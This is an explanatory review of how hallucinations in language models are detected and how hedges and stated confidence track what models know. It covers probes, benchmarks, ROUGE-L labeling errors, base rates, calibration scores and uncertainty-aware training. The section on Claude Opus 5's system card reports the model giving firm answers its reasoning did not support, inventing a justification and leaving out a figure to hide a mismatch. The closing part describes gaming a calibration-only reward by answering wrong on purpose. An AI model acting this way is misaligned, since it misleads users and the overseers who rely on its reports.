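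*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared activations with signals from the model's output. Adding activations to those signals raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by at most 0.004 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a fixed database. For one of the two models, knowing only which identifier the question was about gave an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could do well on that task without detecting anything about truth.

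These gains are much smaller than the lead Obeso and colleagues report, but they compared trained probes with single, untrained measures of uncertainty, while the later study combined the output signals into a strong baseline. Long answers may also leave more room for improvement than short ones.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning did little to improve error prediction over a baseline that included difficulty. They could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so some of the signal reflected the particular attempt.

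A probe trained on one style of question may also be of little use on another. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in two small models, the internal patterns for correctness were almost unrelated across science questions, school biology questions and questions about misconceptions.

Obeso and colleagues also found evidence that their probes do not depend on information held only by the model that wrote the answer. They passed one model's text through a second model and applied a probe trained on that second model's activations. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's text. The second model had no access to the first one's activations, so its probe must have used the text and the second model's stored information about the subject.

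### Closed models

The developers of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude don't release the models' activations, so outsiders can't train probes on them. Cheang and colleagues studied only open models for this reason. In practice, the developer has to build the probe, and outsiders can do little to check how well it works.

Because the probes transfer between models, a user can partly work around this by passing a closed model's answer through an open model and probing the open model's activations. The extra pass adds computation. The results come from five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the probes were less accurate on text from larger models, perhaps because that text contains true facts that the checking model hasn't learned. A small open model may therefore wrongly flag many correct statements from the strongest chatbots.

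## How reliable the detectors are

Most of the AUROC figures for sampling, source checks and probes come from separate studies, which used different models, questions and definitions of a wrong answer. A detector that scored 0.85 in one study may be worse than one that scored 0.75 in another. Comparing detectors fairly requires running them on the same answers. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this, although only one includes source checks, and it tests them on very small models.

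### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, summaries, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with reference answers and labeled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The study excluded abstentions. Detectors that need training learned from 60% of each dataset, and the scores come from a separate 20%. The table gives the average AUROC of nine detectors.

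| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe trained on labeled answers) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (probe trained on labeled answers) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SEP (probe that estimates semantic entropy) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CCS (probe trained without labels) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
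| Word probabilities of one answer | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Either SAPLMA or MIND had the highest average for every model. CCS and SEP also use activations, but CCS was among the weakest detectors and SEP did well on only one model. The ranking changed with the task. For Llama 3.2 3B, MIND led on science questions (0.81) and tool use (0.88), but on programming it scored 0.66, lower than the 0.77 from asking the model to judge its own answer. On one-sentence summaries, no detector exceeded 0.70 for any of the four models.

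The weak results slightly overstate how well the detectors work. If a detector rated right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones on the test set, Li and colleagues reversed its scores, so no result could fall below 0.5. A useless detector would therefore average somewhat more than 0.5, especially on small datasets. One programming dataset had only 33 test answers, and the 95% confidence interval for word probabilities ran from 0.30 to 0.77.

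Semantic entropy did much worse than the AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, and some of the gap seems to come from how the test was set up. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHalDet measured an AUROC of 0.71, while *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.83. Both used GPT-4o mini to label the answers, but OpenHalDet drew five answers per question instead of ten and excluded refusals, which *The Illusion of Progress* counted as hallucinations. The difference of 0.12 between the two tests is larger than many of the differences between methods in the table.

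Li and colleagues timed detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Methods that use the word probabilities or activations from a single answer mostly took about 5 seconds per 100 examples, while most of those that draw five extra answers took over 430. The slower methods also performed better in this small test. A score based on the probabilities of five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for the probes SAPLMA and MIND. On the full versions of the same datasets, both probes averaged 0.72 and the sampling score 0.70. The probes probably did badly in the small test because they had only about 60 labeled examples per dataset to train on, although the small test's scores are also noisy, with only about 20 test answers per dataset.

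Pawar and colleagues tested 13 methods that also work on closed models, because they need only sampled answers and word probabilities. For GPT-5.4, the best method on each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. Across four models, the best classifier trained on both signals had an AUROC within 0.05 of the top method's in 20 of 26 comparisons. Such a classifier is therefore a sensible first choice for a developer who has labeled answers.

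### A small test that includes source checks

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors, two of which check sources. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three sets, giving 600 answers in total. With all the answers pooled, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC (0.69), followed by the consistency of five sampled answers (0.64). Each needed five extra runs of the language model per question. A check against the supplied context needed none and scored 0.58, and a check against retrieved evidence scored 0.45.

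The top two methods change places if the AUROC is computed separately for each model and question set and then averaged, with consistency scoring 0.69 and self-evaluation 0.63. The choice matters because the models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of a set of Google queries, and only 2.5% of a set of school science questions. A detector that only identified which set a question came from would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91, better than all six real detectors. Averaging avoids this problem but gives a lot of weight to the science questions, where consistency's score of 0.93 is based on only five wrong answers.

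The retrieval check gave nearly every answer the same score, about 0.94, so it barely distinguished between them. The poor results for source checks therefore don't show that such checks fail in general. Semantic entropy, a separate judge model and the retrieval check also tended to rate right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores, which a developer without labeled answers would not have known to do.

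Cherif also proposes saving money by sending low-risk questions to the cheaper context check and the rest to the sampling methods. The estimated AUROC of 0.63, at about three extra runs per question, is a weighted average of the separate methods' scores. Cherif did not measure the combined system.

### When the labels are wrong

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Labeling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and a reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer that this sequence covers and the share of the reference that it covers. Researchers commonly label an answer as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

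Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so the score is 0.29 and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model writes "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule counts the wrong date as correct.

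Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to Google queries. They judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini labeled as hallucinations. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

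Several detectors scored much lower when GPT-4o mini's labels replaced the ROUGE-L labels. On the Google queries, the AUROC of Mistral's word probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.58, a drop of 31%. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Semantic entropy fell less, from an average of 0.78 to 0.71 across three question sets. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of both semantic entropy and word probabilities rose slightly.

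Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as wrong, so a detector that gives long answers high hallucination scores will match those labels whether or not the answers are true. EigenScore, which compares the activations of several sampled answers, had scores that correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four repetitions, the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the answers contained no new information.

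Length also carried some real information, because wrong answers tended to be longer even under GPT-4o mini's labels. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A new detector should at least beat this baseline. But length is not dependable. It was one of the visible features that hardly helped Pandey and colleagues find errors in short answers from Apple's model.

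OpenHalDet relies on labels from GPT-4o mini, which are better than ROUGE-L's but still contain mistakes. Random labeling mistakes push every AUROC toward 0.5 and can hide a good detector. When the labels and a detector make similar mistakes, for example because both are biased by answer length, the detector looks better than it is.

### When errors are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the chance that a flagged answer is wrong does. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A detector catches 40 of the 50 errors and also flags 95 of the 950 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, mark actual errors. The table applies the same detector to models with higher and lower error rates.

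| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% | 0.1% |

As the model improves, the detector has fewer errors to find but raises about as many false alarms. With only 10 errors per 1,000 answers, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2% to keep 30% of its flags correct. The table also assumes that the detector still catches 80% of the errors. A sampling method may catch fewer, since Tan and colleagues found that the errors of larger models are more often systematic.

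The detector in this example is better than most real ones, including Obeso and colleagues' best probe. An AUROC of 0.75 is close to the best averages in OpenHalDet. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 37% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With 50 errors per 1,000 answers, only about 16% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

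HalluScan includes a set of science questions on which only 5 of 200 answers were wrong. Cherif scored the flags by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of errors caught. With cut-offs tuned on either of the other question sets, the average F1 was 0.06, hardly better than the 0.05 from flagging every answer. Tuning the cut-offs on the science questions themselves raised it to 0.19. At that score, a detector that caught all five errors would be right in about one flag out of ten.

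Whether it is enough for 30% of flags to be right depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag triggers a web search, the system runs 135 searches instead of 1,000 and still checks 40 of the 50 errors. If each flag shows the user a warning, seven in ten warnings are false, and people may start to ignore them. A developer can also raise the share of flags that are right by running the detector only on questions where errors are common, such as those about obscure people.

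### Whether detection is possible without labeled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program can learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. They represent the truth as a set of statements, K, from a known list of sets that each describe one way the world might be. A second set, G, contains everything the model might output. The detector sees the statements in K one at a time, and it can check whether any particular statement belongs to G or to any given set on the list. After each statement, it guesses whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on, however late.

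"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a detector trained only on true statements can exist only if a program could identify K, the full set of true statements, from the same examples. Given a list of candidate sets that includes K, the program would run the detector on each set as if it were a model's output. The detector would eventually reject every set that contains a false statement. The examples would rule out every set that lacks a true one, leaving only K. Gold (1967) and Angluin (1980) had already shown that identifying a set from its members alone is impossible for most lists of this kind.

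Suppose, for example, that K is either the numbers from 1 up to some unknown limit or all whole numbers, and that the model can output any whole number. The detector is shown 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it has decided by 50 that the model makes no errors, the examples may only repeat the numbers up to 50 from then on, in which case K ends at 50 and the model does make errors. Once the detector changes its verdict, the examples can continue with 51, and the same cycle can repeat forever. The paper's own example, in which K is all the multiples of an unknown number, does not show this problem, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies K.

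Detection becomes possible when the detector is given false statements labeled as false. The detector checks whether the model could output any of them and reports hallucination if it could. If every false statement eventually appears with its label, the detector's verdict will eventually be right for any list.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their assumptions mostly favor the detector, since it has unlimited computing power and examples without mistakes, so detection should be harder in practice. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model ever makes an error. But today's chatbots are already known to make errors, and users want to know whether a particular answer is wrong. The detector in the proof also can't use a model's probabilities or look anything up. Semantic entropy needs no labeled errors, and it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones more often than chance.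 The theorem allows for useful scores on single answers because it only rules out a guaranteed verdict on the whole model.

The positive result fits OpenHalDet's findings, where the leading probes were trained on labeled errors and did poorly when they had few of them. But the theorem doesn't specify how many labels a detector needs, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

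## Whether a model's stated confidence matches what it knows

Most chatbot users see a model's answer without a detector's score. The answer may include a hedge such as "probably" or a figure such as "90% sure". The reliability of this wording depends on how well it matches both the chance that the answer is right and the model's internal confidence in it.

### Accuracy, internal confidence and wording

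Researchers usually measure internal confidence by repeated sampling. If 18 of 20 sampled answers agree with the answer the user saw, the model's internal confidence in that answer is 90%. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed in 2024 that a model's wording should match this figure, and Yona and colleagues adopt the idea in their 2026 paper. They call such wording faithful. Faithful output only has to match the model's internal state, whereas avoiding all hallucinations would require the output to match the world.

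A model can report its internal confidence faithfully and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago in 18 of 20 runs and tells the user that it is 90% sure. Its stated confidence matches how often it gives that answer, but Obama was born in Honolulu. If the model is just as consistent and states the same confidence on 100 answers, but only 30 are right, its stated confidence is 60 percentage points too high.

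A calibrated model can also be unfaithful. The model described earlier was perfectly calibrated because it marked all ten of its answers "60% sure" and got six right. If its internal confidence was 100% in those six and 20% in the other four, users could not tell from the stated figure which answers it was more sure of.

Faithful wording helps with confabulations but not with systematic errors, which a faithful model would state firmly.

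Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithfulness with a formula from the 2024 paper:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and the average covers every claim in the response. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two claims. Suppose the first has a decisiveness and an internal confidence of 1.0, while the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and an internal confidence of 0.9. The differences are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the response scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A language model rates the decisiveness, and its ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.67, so small differences in faithfulness scores mean little.

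### Two scores for calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all groups. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, c, and the result, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

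Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

Zero is perfect for both. The table works through them for 20 invented answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% | | ECE = 0.15 | 5.10 / 20 = 0.255 |

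The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If all 20 answers were in one group, it would be 0.05 instead of 0.15, because the average stated confidence is 65%, only five points above the accuracy. In that average, underconfidence in the low-confidence answers partly cancels overconfidence in the high-confidence ones.

ECE also ignores discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE would be zero for a model that gave all 20 answers 60% confidence, and also for the model in the table if a developer relabeled its three levels as 70%, 60% and 40%. The relabeled model has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.225 compared with 0.24, because it still gives its less reliable answers lower confidence.

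### Percentages and hedges

These formulas require numbers, but a word like "likely" has no fixed numerical value. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that someone could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or 70% confidence. They still use the average of several people's ratings. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, instead asked annotators for a lower and an upper limit. For English expressions, these were 23 percentage points apart on average, so Terranova and colleagues treat a hedge as a range of probabilities.

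A percentage avoids this ambiguity but can suggest more precision than the model has. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, models favored multiples of five. Some also stated less than 25% confidence in their answer to a four-option question, which makes no sense if one option must be right, because the most likely option then has a probability of at least 25%.

Tao and colleagues compared confidence expressed through hedges with confidence stated as percentages. They trained a small model on people's ratings to convert an answer's wording into a number, then scored several chatbots on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Each table cell gives the ECE (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better). Refusals to answer count as zero confidence in the AUROC and are left out of the ECE.

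| Model | Ordinary wording | Wording when told to hedge | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.81 | 0.29, 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.20, 0.82 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.64 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but its percentages reached an AUROC of 0.72. The model evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful that its ordinary wording didn't convey. Reasoning before answering improved both its hedges and its percentages. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were useless, but its hedges were among the best in the study once the prompt asked for them. A developer therefore has to test both formats on the specific model.

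A model might hedge badly because it lacks a good estimate of its own accuracy, or because it can't put an estimate into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only whether models can put an estimate into words. They gave nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood, and asked them to describe each estimate with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A model scored close to 1 if it used stronger phrases for higher probabilities and used all seven.

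GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78, and most of the smaller models less. GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to the probabilities that reference scales assign to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 for the other models. So finding the right word for a known probability is not the main obstacle for a model like GPT-5.4. But a chatbot answering a question also has to estimate the probability.

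The models did much worse when they had to describe how settled an estimate was. Estimates between 68% and 72% justify more certainty than estimates between 55% and 85%, although both ranges center on 70%. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at only 0.37, and every model mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The scoring method was part of the problem, since GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 under a different measure of spread. Putting the summary figures in the prompt did not help, so the difficulty was not the arithmetic.

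### Errors without a hedge

Users rarely ask models for a confidence figure, so the hedging that models do unprompted matters most in practice. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked 142 factual questions of five open models, from Gemma 3 27B to gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a clear version and one with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

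Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but unhedged answers were still wrong too often for users to take the lack of a hedge as a sign of reliability.

Hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56, because the models rarely hedged. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If answers were scored only as hedged or not, the AUROC would be 0.5 plus half the difference between those rates, or about 0.57. The published figure is slightly lower because it uses a three-level scale, which also separates plain statements from emphatic ones, such as those with "definitely". Only 2.1% of wrong answers were emphatic, so most were plain statements.

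The missing detail made errors more common but barely changed how the models worded their answers. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. The share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% on clear questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. The models hedged 27.3% of their errors on incomplete questions and 22.3% on clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed, such as which chief they took the question to mean, in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

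Sadi and colleagues counted "likely" and "generally" as unhedged, so some of the errors in the 75.3% figure did carry a mild warning. The two raters agreed only moderately on the wording at first, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The models may also have hedged less because the instructions asked for concise answers and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Fourteen questions referred to answer options the models could not see. None of these limitations explains why the models hedged so little on questions they could not have fully understood.

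### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

Sadi and colleagues compared wording with accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models had any internal uncertainty to express. Liu and colleagues compared wording with internal confidence for 16 models on ten sets of questions. Their overall score gives equal weight to ten levels of internal confidence, so high confidence on most answers isn't enough for a good score. A model that always uses completely confident wording scores about 0.5.

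Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many wrote in a firm tone even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. A simple instruction to express uncertainty helped, and its exact wording made little difference. Even with the best of four such instructions for each set of questions, no model averaged more than 0.62.

Liu and colleagues then wrote longer prompts, also called MetaFaith, which describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On PopQA, which covers many obscure facts, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 with a simple instruction to 0.75. A version without the description reached 0.69, so the examples of hedges accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Accuracy hardly changed, and human raters preferred the new answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

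A model that used the same half-sure tone for every answer would also score 0.75, by the same arithmetic that gives an always certain model 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the prompt made the model's hedges match its internal doubt or only made it hedge more.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) considered whether a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, in which case a developer could learn to translate it. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

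It was hard to infer even a model's internal confidence from its hedges. For example, a model's "probably" might go with an internal confidence of 80% on one set of questions. When such estimates were applied to new questions from the same set, they were typically off by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On a different set, they were typically off by 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, so estimates learned on trivia might fail on mathematics.

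Models' internal confidence also varied little from one hedge to another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread in confidence between hedges within a set was only 8% of the average, so if the average were 80%, a typical hedge would be about 6 points away from it. The ranking of hedges from least to most confident looked fairly stable across sets mainly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a hedge. When they removed it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So a reader can learn something from whether the model hedges, but much less from which hedge it chooses.

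Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and in all four, internal confidence differed less between hedges. This suggests that at least part of the improvement in MetaFaith scores came from hedging more often rather than from choosing hedges more precisely.

Improving calibration does not always improve faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tested a published prompt designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy by having the model recall facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence. On PopQA, the prompt cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.21. Developers can train for either property and have to choose which to measure.

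### Confidence in seven languages

Most of this research uses English. Terranova and colleagues put the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions to 23 versions of open models in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They compared four measures of confidence: the probability of the chosen option's letter, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, the model's hedges, and the percentage it stated.

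The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling and hedges, and the percentages were the worst. Asking for a hedged answer also seemed to make the letter probabilities less calibrated. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 with an ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedge and gave examples. Post-training worsened the calibration of the internal measures but improved that of the stated ones, perhaps because models that follow instructions better are also better at reporting confidence in the requested form.

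The ranking may not hold for ordinary conversation. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges had an ECE of 0.49 and average word probabilities had an ECE of 0.54, both very poor. Letter probabilities can't be used for open questions, which have no answer letters.

The models were best calibrated in English of the seven languages. The difference was statistically significant for every language except French, and language still mattered after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A chatbot's confidence may therefore be less reliable for someone who asks in Hindi than in English, even on questions it answers equally well in both languages. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in the largest chatbots. The tool that converted hedges into numbers may also work better in English, which could exaggerate the gap for hedges but not for percentages.

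### Doubts that Claude Opus 5 left out

Developers' own tests show these problems in larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model answers without searching the web. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 0.49, better than the older Opus 4.8 but worse than Anthropic's two Mythos models.

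Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. Since it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, it must have declined fewer questions. If the figures are percentage points, Opus 5 would no longer score higher than Opus 4.8 once the penalty for a wrong answer reached about twice the credit for a right one.

The card's overconfidence section covers a much narrower skill. A simulated colleague shows Claude a command that would not have worked, written for an unfamiliar software tool, and asks for something similar. Claude should read the documentation before running a command that might change the system. Opus 5 did this better than any earlier Claude model and scored close to the maximum.

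Anthropic used automated tools to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. In the clearest worrying pattern, the model gave firm final answers that its private reasoning did not support. Most of these cases involved mathematics.

In one example, Claude had to say which cube could be folded from a flat pattern. In its reasoning, it guessed that the usual answer to such puzzles was B and ended, "Hmm, without clearer net, I'll go with B." Claude left this doubt out of its answer to the user and invented a reason for choosing B. It claimed that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent at the edges, but it had not done that analysis.

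This case also shows a weakness in measuring internal confidence by sampling. If Claude chose B in every run because B is the usual answer, its measured internal confidence would be 100% and its firm reply would count as perfectly faithful, even though the reasoning shows that the answer was a guess. Checking the written reasoning can catch cases that sampling misses.

Anthropic's researchers studied an early version of the model with a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. They applied it to conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model was inventing facts while its activations represented the content as a fabrication. Because the researchers chose flagged conversations, the finding does not show how often this happens.

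The card also gives no rate for overconfident answers in training, and models may behave differently there than they do with users. But people inside and outside Anthropic who tried the model before its release also reported overconfident claims that it later withdrew. Severe cases seem to be rare. In monitored internal use, less than 0.01% of outputs misled the user about how the model had reached its answer. In one of these, Claude calculated 3,300, found that this was not an option, and chose another answer. It then left a figure out of its explanation to hide the mismatch.

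Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, compared a draft of the card with the company's internal records. It judged that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the card and plans to develop new tests of overconfidence.

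## Training models to state and act on their uncertainty

### The behavior developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce harm from a model's mistakes, along with trying to avoid mistakes and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

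Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. It makes calibration part of honesty. In the passage quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec ranked the two separately. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the easiest kind of instruction to override, and "Do not lie" was one level higher.

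A written rule does not identify which of a model's answers are doubtful. Claude Opus 5 sometimes guessed in its private reasoning and then gave a firm answer, although its constitution forbids this. Developers therefore also try to train models directly to express uncertainty, either by giving them examples to imitate or by rewarding them for stating their confidence honestly.

### Learning from "sure" and "unsure" examples

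Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The examples usually include a correct answer to every question, even those the model could not have answered itself. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this teaches the model to guess, because the examples never include an admission of ignorance.

In one method, the model first answers every training question once. If its answer is right, the researchers add "I am sure" to the training example. If it is wrong, they keep the correct answer in the example but add "I am unsure". After training on these examples, the model answers a new question and then states whether it is sure.

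The R-Tuning paper compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when the right answers come first. R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. For the largest model, it raised average precision on exam questions from 52% to 69% in subjects covered by the training data, and from 67% to 77% in new subjects. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so the gain may not come entirely from confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

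The main weakness is that the labels apply to only one model. A stronger model trained on the same examples will learn to express doubt about answers it gets right, and a weaker one will learn to express confidence in answers it gets wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured this mismatch in models that decide whether to solve a problem or pass it on. When they used the decisions of a Qwen3-1.7B trained to assess itself, the share of problems it attempted almost equaled the share it could solve. When they used the decisions of the larger Qwen3-8B instead, the share Qwen3-1.7B attempted was about 11 percentage points higher than the share it could solve.

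Training can also make the labels outdated by changing what the model can do. Yang and colleagues labeled each problem by whether the original model could solve it, then trained models to output only the label. On average, these models kept only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so a label that was correct before training could easily be wrong afterwards.

Training only a small set of added weights, or mixing ordinary problems into the training data, avoided this damage, preserving nearly all of Qwen3-4B's mathematical ability. But the resulting decisions were still less accurate than those from reinforcement learning, with macro F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.75 compared with 0.85.

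### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as right-or-wrong tests do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence, q, with each answer and subtract a penalty for the gap between q and the result:

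reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the squared difference used in the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The final term, (q − p)², is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table gives the average reward for three answers at different levels of stated confidence.

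| Chance of being right | States 20% | States 60% | States 90% | States 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues see this risk in two earlier methods. Under the combined reward, this trick earns zero, less than the model can earn from any answer with some chance of being right.

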